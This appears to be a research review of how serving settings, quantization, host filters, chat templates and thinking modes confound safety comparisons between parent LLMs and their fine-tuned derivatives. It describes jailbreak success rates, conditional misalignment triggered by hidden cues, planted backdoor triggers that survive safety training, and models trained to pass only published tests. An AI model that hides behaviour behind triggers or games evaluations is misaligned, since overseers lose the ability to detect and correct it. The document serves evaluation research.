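Servers save time by processing several requests together in a batch. The number of requests in the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, examined whether this affects refusals. In the first experiment, Kadadekar used greedy decoding to run the same prompts at different batch sizes on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, then compared the labels an automatic scorer gave the answers.

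The label changed in 0.51 percent of safety cases, compared with 0.14 percent of cases that tested knowledge or reasoning. A manual review of 63 changed cases found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17. The rest were scoring errors, which occurred, for example, when the model reworded a refusal. Kadadekar estimates the corrected rate for safety cases at about 0.16 percent, close to the uncorrected rate for knowledge and reasoning, so the higher raw rate is not good evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. At the corrected rate, a test with 400 requests would have less than one changed answer on average.

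The corrected rate is uncertain, because the paper has one author and one person reviewed the 63 cases. However, a larger experiment with 15 models also found no general tendency for batching to affect safety labels more than others, as safety labels changed 0.94 times as often. Of the changes between refusing and complying, 159 went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The rate of change ranged from 0 to 2.39 percent across models. It tended to be higher in models whose wording changed more often (a correlation of 0.91), so a tester could look for unstable wording before running a full safety test at several batch sizes.

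Another experiment tested whether the other requests in a batch affect how safely the model behaves. It found no overall effect, but it could not have detected one smaller than 4.7 points. Only 31 changes occurred, 28 of them in the unsafe direction. The experiment could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22 percent of cases, so it does not rule out a small effect.

The best evidence that rounding causes these changes comes from a test of batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of the arithmetic the same for every batch size. Kadadekar selected 55 cases whose labels had changed before and ran them again in vLLM. The label changed in 22 cases with the standard kernels and in none with the batch-invariant ones. Because all 55 cases were already known to be unstable, this result can't be used to estimate how often ordinary requests are affected. The test also covered only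 three small models on one version of vLLM and one kind of GPU.

Batching can have a larger effect on mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of each layer into many small networks called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts and uses only a few of them. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models in vLLM on 472 harmful requests, some of them wrapped in jailbreak instructions. Each greedy test was repeated four times with the requests in a different order. The attack success rate changed by at most 2.75 points, or 13 requests, which is still far more than the rate in the batching study would suggest. The jailbreaks may have brought more requests close to the border between refusal and compliance, and rounding can also change the result when two experts' scores are nearly tied.

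### Running fewer experts

Reducing the number of active experts makes these models faster, and in vLLM it takes one line of configuration. The weight file stays the same, but the engine skips part of the computation. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite a study that recommends keeping about two thirds of the experts the router would normally select, and they checked how this affects refusals in nine models.

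Under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, harmful answers became significantly more common in three of the nine models. The attack success rate rose by 18.4 points for Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6 to 65.0 percent), 9.5 for OLMoE and 6.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, all well above the 2.75-point noise. Human reviewers put the rise for Qwen1.5-MoE at 13.6 points, lower than the automatic judge's 18.4 but still large. The three models' accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3, became safer.

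Most of the increase in ASR arises at the start of the answer. When the researchers used all the usual experts for the prompt and the first generated token, and fewer after that, at most 0.9 points of the increase remained. This fits the evidence from chat templates that whether an aligned model refuses is largely determined by the end of the prompt. The SafeStart method keeps all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens. On 889 new requests, running fewer experts throughout raised the ASR by 5.8 to 21.4 points, compared with 0.6 to 2.6 points with SafeStart.

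Reducing the number of active experts through a setting changes the deployment context, because the weights stay the same and the operator can undo it. If someone deletes experts and publishes the smaller file, the result is a derivative. The two models could give the same answers, but everyone who downloads the published file gets the change. A tester who finds that a derivative of Qwen1.5-MoE is 18 points less safe than its parent should therefore check the number of active experts before blaming the fine-tuning.

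### When is a quantized model a new derivative?

The same distinction applies to quantization, which stores or computes numbers with fewer bits. Someone who rounds the weights to four bits and uploads the file has made a derivative by conversion. An engine that loads the original 16-bit file and rounds the weights in memory is part of the deployment context. An engine that compresses its cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens is also part of the deployment context, because this compression does not change the weights. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite studies in which compressing this cache removed refusals with little loss of accuracy.

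The evidence on quantized weights is mixed. According to the same paper's literature review, several studies found that quantization or pruning changes how models respond to jailbreaks, but a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal found weight quantization close to neutral for most models. Kadadekar reports that quantization had much larger effects than batching in companion studies on the same software. These last two findings do not necessarily conflict, because an effect can be much larger than 0.16 percent and still be small. A tester cannot assume that a particular four-bit file is either as safe as the original or less safe.

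Rounding the weights can also erase part of what fine-tuning changed. Many developers train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra numbers, and then merge it into the parent's weights for release. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, examined a deliberately small adapter for NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. The typical change to a weight was only 1.5 percent of the distance to the next number the 16-bit format can store, so most weights rounded back to their old values.

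They measured the loss by comparing the size of the change before and after rounding:

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert W' - W \rVert}{\lVert D \rVert}$$

Here $W$ stands for the parent's weights, $D$ for the change the adapter was meant to make, and $W'$ for the weights in the released file. In the 16-bit release $\kappa$ was 0.34, so about two thirds of the change was lost. Merging the same adapter into NVIDIA's release, whose affected parts use mostly 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, lost 93 percent of the change and left the 4-bit parts exactly as they were. The change that survived also pointed in a different direction from the intended one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26 in the 16-bit release.

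Sandha and colleagues tested coding and general abilities, not safety, and their adapter was unusually small. Only 7 percent of the adapter's change survived rounding to 16 bits after 5 training steps, but 34 percent survived after 100 steps, when the change was larger. If an update is small, a developer who tests the model with a separate adapter may be testing something quite different from the released file. The compressed release could be missing most of the update, so it could look as safe as the parent even if the update weakened refusal, or it could lack a safety fix that the update was meant to add.

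A tester can separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of compression in a four-bit derivative by comparing it with a four-bit version of the parent made with the same conversion tool. The two sets of weights can still round differently, so the comparison measures the effects of fine-tuning that remain after compression, which may be all that a user of the four-bit file needs to know.

### Filters that stay with the host

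A company that hosts a model can filter out harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. These filters are part of the deployment context and do not come with the weights, so a derivative that someone runs at home lacks them even if its weights are an exact copy.

Suppose that a filter blocks a share $b$ of the harmful answers that a model would otherwise give. The ASR that users of the service see is then

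$$Y_{\text{hosted}} = (1-b)\,Y_{\text{weights}}$$

Suppose the parent's weights fulfil 20 percent of harmful requests and the filter blocks 90 percent of the harmful answers. Testing the service gives an ASR of 2 percent, and testing the same weights without the filter gives 20 percent. The 18-point gap is entirely a context effect. If a derivative fulfils 40 percent of the requests without a filter, it would score 4 percent behind the same filter, so a 20-point weights effect would look like a 2-point one. In practice $b$ could also differ between the two models, for example if the filter is worse at recognising harmful answers in the derivative's style.

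A filter can look perfect if a tester judges its output with the same classifier that does the filtering. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, as a judge, but a host could also use it as a filter. If a tester then used it to judge the answers that passed the filter, with the same input and threshold, all of them would count as safe, including any harmful ones that the classifier missed.

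Hosts can also change their services between two tests. *JailbreakBench* reports such a change for GCG, the automated attack that Lyu and colleagues also ran. After the benchmark's attack prompts became public, the success rate of the GCG prompts on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5 percent, "likely due to safety patches". An outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights, a filter or something else. A difference between an old score for a hosted parent and a new score for a derivative could therefore reflect a patch to the service.

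Hosting can affect safety test results even for open models, whose weights anyone can download. *JailbreakBench* reports differences of 1 to 3 percent in attack success rate (ASR) between running some open models locally and running them through the hosting company Together AI, and it recommends local runs. Of the 200 engines that Pape and colleagues counted, 51 are hosted platforms, all proprietary, and 28 are routers that pass requests to other providers. A router can send two requests from the same test to different providers, which may use different engines or versions of the model.

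If the parent's weights are public, a tester can avoid the host's filters by running both models on the same local engine. For closed models such as GPT-4o-mini, which Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned, only the provider can do this.

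## Is testing both models in one shared context enough?

Running a parent and its derivative on the same engine, with the same template, prompt and sampling settings, removes most of the errors described so far. The difference between their scores is then the weights effect in that context. That difference can still be misleading, because the shared format may be familiar to only one of them, and the derivative may have acquired a behaviour that appears only in other contexts.

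### When only one model knows the format

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model with a new template. The parent's native format is the one its makers trained it with or recommend, and the derivative's is the new template. A tester can give both models the same tokens or give each model its native format.

| Comparison | What stays constant | What varies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tokens for both | The exact string that each model continues | How well each model knows that kind of string | Mistaking confusion in an unfamiliar format for a change in safety |
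| Native format for each | Each model gets the kind of input it learned to answer | The template, any default system prompt and often the length limit | Crediting the weights with an effect of the template |

The choice of shared context can change the result greatly. In Lyu and colleagues' template grid, the derivative trained with the Alpaca text template is 2 points less safe than its parent when both run in the minimal chat template, and 41 points less safe when both run in the Alpaca one. The gap is 55 points when each model runs in its own format, because that comparison also includes the effect of the template itself.

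Both same-token figures are real effects of the weights, but such comparisons are harder to interpret when one model cannot use the shared format properly.

### Pretrained models given a chat format

A base model is pretrained to continue text and has no chat format of its own. It is the parent of the first chat model in its family. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) says that base models do not refuse harmful requests. To compare the internal activations of base and chat models, the researchers used each model's native format, putting the opening part of the chat template before each instruction for the chat models and nothing before it for the base models.

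*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models refuse when the prompt looks like a conversation. The researchers gave three base models and their chat versions 100 harmful instructions and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the instructions and the chat versions refused 90 percent.

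The prompt format varied across the base models. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with Qwen's chat template, so the base and chat versions got the same tokens. The base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense in Gemma's template, so the researchers renamed the model's role "assistant" and added colons. LLaMA 1 7B got plain labels for the user and the assistant. Its chat version, Vicuna, normally has a system prompt. The researchers removed it for the base model so that the model could not learn from it how to behave. The average gap of 42 points therefore probably includes some effects of format.

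Those effects can be very large for a base model. A commenter on the post reports that Pythia 12B refused 13 percent of harmful requests with plain speaker labels and 100 percent with Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers but contains no safety rules. Many of the refusals with the system prompt were claims that the model did not understand or could not help. According to another commenter, a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" has fewer scruples than an "assistant". On this view, the format determines whose words a base model predicts, so there may be no neutral format in which to measure its safety.

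Nonsense answers make the base model look safer on one common measure, attack success rate (ASR), but less safe on another, a count of refusal phrases, where they count as failures to refuse. If a tester had run Gemma's base model in the unaltered chat template, chat training might have appeared to damage safety on the first measure and improve it on the second.

Some pretrained models can already use a chat template. Commenters on the post point out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models. They suspect the same of Qwen 1.5, which would explain why its base model handled the template. A tester therefore cannot tell from the word "base" in a model's name which formats the model can use.

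Even the first few tokens of a reply can determine how a base model behaves. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B the 200 unsafe requests in the public XSTest test, supplied the opening of each answer and let the model continue. One opening led to harmful answers 42.4 percent of the time, and another that differed only in punctuation and white space did so 0.2 percent of the time. The researchers had picked the safer opening because it improved the model's mathematics, but it also made the model's pattern of refusals more like that of two fine-tuned versions, one for chat and one for reasoning.

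Latif and colleagues tested the same base model on SORRY-Bench, where it gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent of requests, compared with 3.9 percent for the final Instruct version and 7.6 percent for the final Think version. The base model got raw text, and the later versions got their own chat templates. The requests and judges differ from those in the XSTest experiment, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But in that experiment, switching between the two openings moved the base model's score by more than the 35 points that separate the base and Instruct models here, so this gap alone doesn't show how much chat training changed the weights.

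The comparison is especially doubtful for a version that Olmo's developers trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, on general tasks. This version gave unsafe answers to 55.7 percent of requests, so it appears 16.7 points less safe than its parent. The training may have weakened a tendency to refuse, or the base model may have continued some requests as if they were passages from a document instead of answering them. Running the base model in the derivative's template would help distinguish these explanations, if its answers there are coherent.

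### Derivatives that think before they answer

A reasoning-tuned derivative writes a thinking section before its final answer. If the shared format leaves no room for this section, the derivative runs in a mode its developer did not intend. Requiring the section instead forces the parent to produce something it may never have learned to write.

The same Qwen3 weights can run with thinking on or off, so the effect of thinking can be measured by itself. Latif and colleagues did this at four model sizes. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were unsafe.

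| Size | Thinking off | Thinking on | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | +5.7 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.1 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | +2.5 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 |

On requests that got a final answer in both modes, the increase was statistically significant for the three smaller models and just short of significance for the 8B model. The 4B and 8B models ran with weights compressed to four bits, so their results could differ at full precision.

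These effects are as large as some published differences between a parent and its reasoning-tuned derivative. Latif and colleagues also ran VibeThinker-3B's parent, Qwen2.5-3B, in their test with eight answers per request. Both models got the request as a user message without a system prompt. VibeThinker's final answers were unsafe 16.6 percent of the time and Qwen's 12.3 percent. This 4.3-point gap is within the range that thinking alone produced in the Qwen3 models.

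A user who picks VibeThinker gets both the new weights and the thinking, so the native comparison is the relevant one for that user. A researcher who wants to know whether the new weights would be less safe even without thinking needs two more runs, one of VibeThinker with an empty thinking section and one of Qwen with an instruction to reason first. Each run puts the model in a mode that is unnatural for it. If VibeThinker is less safe than Qwen in the native comparison, and also when both models think and when neither does, thinking is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

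The tester also has to decide whether to judge a model's thinking as well as its final answer. Latif and colleagues counted a Qwen3 response as unsafe if either part was unsafe, and turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points. Judging only final answers treats parent and derivative alike, but it misses harmful text in the thinking, which users of open models can read. If the thinking counts too, the derivative has an extra way to fail that the parent lacks. The tester can report both rates instead of choosing one.

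Of the studies described here, only the Qwen 1.5 comparison clearly used the same tokens for a pretrained model and its chat version. The others adapted the format to at least one of the models. Adapting the format is usually sensible, but readers can easily make the mistake of attributing the result to the weights alone.

The best approach is to read some of each model's answers to harmless questions first, then run both kinds of comparison. If a model cannot answer such questions coherently in a format, its safety score in that format means little. If both models are coherent and the two comparisons agree, the choice of format does not affect the conclusion. If the comparisons disagree, the scores from the shared formats show how much of the gap comes from the format.

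### A disposition that the standard test does not show

The second problem can arise even when both models handle the shared format well. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a side effect of fine-tuning called emergent misalignment. Earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user can also begin to give dangerous advice or praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Adding harmless examples to the training data seemed to prevent this. The researchers tested whether these examples removed the behaviour or only hid it.

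They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of two datasets. One paired coding requests with insecure code, and the other paired everyday requests with helpful answers written by GPT-4.1. The share of insecure code ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and they trained on each mixture with three random seeds. OpenAI gave them access to fine-tuning without its safety filters, so those filters cannot explain their results, though they might explain what Fraser and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini derivatives.

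The test had eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Each derivative answered every question 100 times at temperature 1, which gives 2,400 answers for each mixture. The standard version had no system prompt. The other version used the same questions, but a system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

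| Model | No system prompt, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

In the standard test, a GPT-4o derivative trained almost entirely on insecure code gave fewer than 10 misaligned answers out of 2,400. With the coding prompt, a derivative whose training data was only one fifth insecure code gave more than 500. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data. Other coding contexts also triggered it, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model.

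Averages over the eight questions also hid some of the behaviour. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers after training on some intermediate mixtures than after training on mixtures with more insecure code. The researchers checked this by training six seeds at three of the mixtures, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. So more bad training data does not always make a model worse on a given question.

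Further training on harmless data almost eliminated the misaligned behaviour. The researchers took models trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 harmless examples. After the full 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test and 0.41 percent with the coding prompt, about ten times as many. If all 2,400 answers counted, that is about ten misaligned answers against one. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the answers were independent, but it is far smaller than the difference in the mixtures.

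### Did the untuned parent get the same prompt?

The 22.3 percent rate can't be attributed to the change in weights without the untuned parent's score with the same coding prompt. Answering a personal question in code is an odd task that might lead any model to write something a judge marks as misaligned. Fine-tuning would account for the whole rate if untuned GPT-4o scored 0 with this prompt, but for only about 2 points if it scored 20 percent, in which case the result would mostly reflect the prompt.

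The researchers report no score for untuned GPT-4o with the coding prompt in the mixing experiment, but other results suggest it would be close to zero. In the experiment with 10,000 harmless examples, they compare the 0.41 percent with an untuned baseline of 0 percent, although they do not name the baseline's prompt. The 0.41 percent is itself evidence, because those derivatives got the same coding prompt as the ones that scored 22 percent. If the prompt alone caused misaligned answers, the later training would have had to remove that effect as well. The prompt also cannot explain why the average rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code.

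Another experiment in the same paper, on inoculation prompting, did include the control. This method adds a system prompt during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to generalise it. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. They then tested the resulting models alongside untuned GPT-4.1 and versions trained on secure code, using the same set of system prompts for all three groups. Even harmless prompts, such as one that described a truthful assistant, produced misaligned answers in the inoculated models but not in the other two groups.

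The two controls rule out different explanations. If the untuned parent behaves well under a prompt, the prompt alone does not cause the misalignment. If the version trained on secure code also behaves well, learning to write code is not enough to cause it either. That leaves some combination of the insecure answers and the inoculation prompt as the explanation.

### Which contexts to test

However many tests are run, they cannot by themselves show that a derivative has inherited its parent's whole disposition, because a system prompt can contain any text. But some contexts are much more informative than others, and a tester can choose a few of them for reasons stated in advance.

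| Context | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The parent's native format | The parent's makers trained and usually tested its safety here, so a loss here contradicts what they published |
| The derivative's training format | New behaviour is most likely to appear here |
| A minimal format, with no more than the labels needed to get an answer | It shows what happens when the template and system prompt are missing |
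| The intended deployment | Most users will meet the model here |

Both models should be tested in every context on the list, which gives at most eight scores and often fewer, because some contexts coincide. For a derivative trained in its parent's template and released without a system prompt, the first, second and fourth contexts may be nearly identical.

Testers are most likely to leave out the derivative's training format. Tests in this format should include the template and the system prompts and fixed phrases that recur in the training examples. In support of this, Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment when prompts imitated the coding task in the mixtures. They also found it in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Those models had seemed safe in earlier tests, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when a question came with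 a similar classroom explanation. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same explanation.

The exact wording of the prompt can matter too. In one experiment, researchers used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using answers it had written itself. The trained model gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time under the original prompt, but none under a harmless variation or one with the opposite meaning. A tester who only paraphrased the training prompt would have missed the misalignment.

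The intended deployment can differ from a chat test in more than its template. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat at their training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed their misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. If people will use a derivative as an agent, the list should include the tools and instructions it will have.

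Testers often don't know how a derivative was trained. The template that comes with the files is a clue, but it reveals little about the wording of the training examples. A tester who lacks this information should report that the second context is missing or is a guess. A clean result in the other three contexts is then weaker evidence. The GPT-4o mixtures might well have passed all three, since none would have contained a coding prompt unless the developer intended the model for coding.

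### What the list cannot rule out

Some cues are in the user's request rather than the deployment context. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The derivative showed no misalignment on ordinary questions. When the researchers set the questions on a boat or a fishing trip, some answers became misaligned, including 8.7 percent of those to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who used all four contexts on the list would have missed this if the test questions never mentioned the sea. A tester who knows the training data should therefore also take some question topics from it.

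Other cues are hard to guess even with the training data at hand. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a question contained a certain formatting instruction, and added an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. With the formatting instruction but no system prompt, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so in nearly all of their answers. The persona also returned when the researchers used the system prompt to tell the models never to adopt unexpected characters. When they asked only for funny role-play, some models answered as Hitler 90 percent of the time and others never did, although the models differed only in their random seed. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

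Someone can also plant a trigger deliberately and choose one that no tester would think of. Dubiński and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers built models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and the behaviour survived later safety training. If the list of test contexts is published, a developer can also easily train a model to pass those tests and no others.

Adding randomly chosen contexts helps a little. Suppose a tester draws 30 system prompts at random from those a company's customers use, and finds no extra misalignment under any of them. If the tests are reliable, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in ten such prompts would bring it out. This is useful evidence about typical use, but very weak evidence about the effect of a cue that occurs in one prompt in 10,000.

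Even a test in the right context can miss the behaviour if it is rare there. At a rate of 0.41 percent, a tester needs about 730 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. With one answer to each of the eight questions, the chance is about 3 percent.

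## What do audits of public derivatives hold fixed?

In most experiments so far, the researchers made the derivatives themselves and therefore knew the parent and the training data. An auditor of publicly uploaded models has to work out each parent from the uploader's notes and choose one way to run models built for different uses. Han and Takahashi (2026) carried out such an audit in *Safety Direction Adapter* to test a repair method, a small change to the weights that strengthens refusal. Their scores from before the repair show how safe a set of public derivatives looks under one protocol.

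### How the audit chose and scored its models

Han and Takahashi used Hugging Face's counts of derivatives from January 2026 to pick four popular families of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their search of these families returned 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters. Keyword filters kept 1,298 of them, and a language model then checked whether each description documented the task, the training method, the data and any safety measures. It found safety information in 147 descriptions and all four items in only 65.

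The researchers made the final selection by hand, keeping nine Llama models and five Qwen models. Two of these 14 are the instruct models, the original developers' own chat versions, which serve as the reference for the other 12. The selection favours well-documented models and includes some that their makers deliberately made less safe. Han and Takahashi therefore warn that its averages do not estimate how safe derivatives on Hugging Face are overall. They also tested two smaller panels of models with 8 and 27 billion parameters.

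The 15 benchmarks contain 12,538 prompts and are grouped into four axes. Safety has five sets of prompts that test for harmful answers, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Cyber has five sets about hacking, Excess has three sets of harmless requests that can look dangerous, and General has two tests of knowledge and reasoning. About 60 percent of the prompts were used to build the repair, so only the other 40 percent count towards the scores.

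Every score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. On Safety and Cyber, a benchmark's score is 100 minus the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. On Excess, it is 100 minus the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses. Each axis score is the plain average of its benchmarks, and the loss is

$$L = S(\text{instruct model}) - S(\text{derivative})$$

A positive loss on Safety or Cyber is thus a rise in ASR, in percentage points.

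The Excess axis helps explain some of the safety results. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a derivative for calling software tools, is 18.5 points safer than the instruct model on Safety, but its acceptance rate for harmless requests is 29.7 points lower. It has probably become more reluctant to answer in general rather than better at recognising harm.

### One system prompt and several unknown settings

All the models received the same system prompt, which begins "You are a helpful, respectful, and honest AI assistant" and tells the model to refuse unsafe requests. It is similar to the safety prompt that Lyu and colleagues tested. Han and Takahashi added two instructions, one about nonsensical questions and one about following requested answer formats.

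Han and Takahashi call this text their chat template, but they do not state which control tokens surrounded it. Each model may have run with the template from its own repository, or all may have shared one. They also do not report the temperature, top-p, length limit or inference engine, or whether the Qwen models had thinking switched on.

Even when an audit uses one test script for every model, a derivative can get a different template or sampling settings from its parent if the script loads them from each model's repository.

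Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their results apply to one serving policy and do not estimate how each model behaves in its native template. This limit matters because a prompt similar to theirs shrank a derivative's safety loss from about eight points to one in Lyu and colleagues' tests. People who run the audited derivatives without Han and Takahashi's prompt could see larger losses than the two report.

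### Which model is the parent?

Meta publishes a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, and a chat version, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The audit compares every Llama model with the chat version, although some derivatives started from the pretrained one. The table shows safety losses in percentage points, and a negative value means the model scored safer than the chat version.

| Model | Starting weights | Distance from instruct weights, percent | Safety loss | Cyber loss |
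|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Is itself the pretrained model | 18.3 | 17.47 | 34.54 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Pretrained | 18.3 | 14.16 | 29.91 |
| code-instruct | Pretrained | 18.3 | 3.05 | 2.13 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Instruct, judging by distance | 1.3 | 5.65 | −4.31 |
| CyberXP Agent | Instruct | 3.8 | 1.98 | −16.21 |
| Abliterated | Instruct, judging by distance | 3.4 | 1.92 | −0.73 |
| APIGen-FC | Instruct, judging by distance | 0.9 | 1.09 | 4.89 |
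| Vikhr-Instruct | Instruct, judging by distance | 2.4 | −6.19 | −11.57 |

Han and Takahashi report an average Safety loss of 4.9 points over all eight models. They reasonably included the pretrained model to test whether their repair would work on it, but it is an ancestor of the instruct model and had no alignment training to lose. Without that model, the average loss falls to 3.1 points.

Aegis and code-instruct also do not belong in an average of losses from the instruct model, because their listed starting point is the pretrained version. Aegis's model card, *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO*, lists that version and 500 training examples, and the uploader's training instructions, *llama 3.2 safe finetuning*, give the same starting point. For code-instruct, the source is a hosting company's page, *ShahriarFerdoush/llama-3.2-1b-code-instruct* (2025). Abaryan's *CyberXP Agent*, in contrast, lists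 the instruct model. Leaving out Aegis and code-instruct as well reduces the average Safety loss to 0.9 points. The Cyber average changes from a loss of 4.8 points over all eight models to a gain of 5.6 points over the remaining five.

The weights themselves support this sorting. Han and Takahashi measured how far one matrix in the middle of each model is from the same matrix in the instruct model:

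$$\delta = 100\,\frac{\lVert W' - W \rVert_F}{\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ is the instruct model's matrix, $W'$ is the other model's, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The distance is 18.3 percent for the pretrained model, Aegis and code-instruct, and between 0.9 and 3.8 percent for the other five. Aegis should match the pretrained model exactly on this matrix, because its adapter changed only the attention matrices and this is not one of them. An auditor who doubts a model card can measure this distance to each candidate parent. The true parent will usually be much closer than the others.

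On Safety, Aegis is 3.3 points safer and code-instruct 14.4 points safer than the pretrained model, their true parent. These gains are no more reliable as measures of alignment than the losses were, because the pretrained model may be unable to use a system prompt or answer in a chat. Someone choosing between Aegis and the instruct model still has reason to prefer the instruct model, but the 14-point gap between them does not show that fine-tuning damaged Aegis.

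This mix-up is easy to make because the audit's search deliberately collected derivatives of both versions under one family name. It may also affect the panel of 8-billion-parameter Llama models. One derivative in that panel, hh_harmful, is 5.5 percent away from the instruct weights, while the other three are at most 0.3 percent away. It probably started from a pretrained model, because a smaller model from the same uploader, *activeDap/Llama-3.2-3B_hh_harmful* (2025), did. Without hh_harmful, the panel's average loss over the four axes drops from 6.0 to 2.2 points.

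It is similarly unclear whether Fraser and colleagues started from instruct models. They write that Llama-3.2-1B, without the "Instruct" suffix, generated the answers for their self-training control. That makes the pretrained version more likely, but authors often shorten model names.

### Can the scores detect a small loss?

Once the true parents are identified, most of the remaining Safety losses are small. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between two models' Safety scores is about 2 points. The losses of APIGen-FC, Abliterated and CyberXP Agent are no larger than that.

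Three language models labelled each answer by majority vote, which adds another source of error. All three agreed on only 22.4 percent of the answers given after the repair, less than the 25 percent expected if each had picked between two labels at random. Han and Takahashi also had a separate AI agent check a sample of the labels. It agreed with the majority on 79 percent of HarmBench answers but only 53 percent of answers from CySecBench, one of the hacking benchmarks. The average gain of 5.6 points on Cyber may therefore be a poor measure of real behaviour.

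The choice of judge can change a result even when the answers stay the same. For the small Llama models, the repair changed the Safety score by +8.5 points according to the majority of judges, +12.1 according to the Qwen judge alone, and −0.1 according to either of the other two. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the exact effect sizes as only indicative. They do not report how much the losses from fine-tuning depend on the judge.

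The Llama instruct model's scores are also strange. Taken literally, they mean it gave in to 44 percent of the prompts on the Safety axis but refused 73 percent of the harmless requests on the Excess axis. The safety prompt may have made it overcautious, but that would not explain the many unsafe answers.

Confused answers can make a model look less safe in this audit. For HarmBench, the judges were told to count an attack as successful if the model "does not clearly refuse". They did so when CodeForged, a derivative in the 27-billion-parameter panel, produced a string of punctuation marks and digits. Aegis also seems to have had trouble with the format. Asked for Pikachu's birthday, it wrote "How many days until the next full moon in July 2022?", and it answered a question about a hacking method with another question. Some of its 14-point loss may come from failing to answer.

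A few models in the audit can serve as a check on the procedure because their makers tried to remove refusal. A sensitive test should show that they are clearly less safe than their parents. The 27-billion-parameter Abliterated model lost 6.4 points on Safety, but the small Abliterated model lost only 1.9, and an 8-billion-parameter model called Uncensored scored 3.8 points higher than its parent. Either the removal barely worked on the last two, or the system prompt and the judges hid its effect. Until someone finds out which, the average loss of 0.9 points is weak evidence that the other derivatives kept their parents' safety.

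### Settings in five studies

The next table compares the audit with four other studies of fine-tuned or distilled models. A dash does not indicate whether the researchers reported the setting.

| Study | Parent | Template | System prompt | Decoding | Engine | Parent and derivative known to match on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi | Instruct models, wrong for at least two derivatives | Control tokens not stated | One safety prompt for all | Not stated | Not stated | System prompt |
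| Fraser and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3, instruct or pretrained unclear | Not in the methods section | Not in the methods section | Temperature 0, and 0.7 with min-p 0.1 | Not in the methods section | Decoding |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Aligned Llama, Gemma and Qwen students | Chat and plain, each model in both | – | – | – | Template |
| Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker test | Qwen2.5-3B | Request sent as a user message | None | Temperature 0.6, eight answers | – | System prompt and decoding |
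| Dubiński and colleagues, GPT models | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Set by OpenAI | None, or a prompt that resembles the training | Temperature 1 in the mixing test | OpenAI's service | System prompt, in the inoculation experiment |

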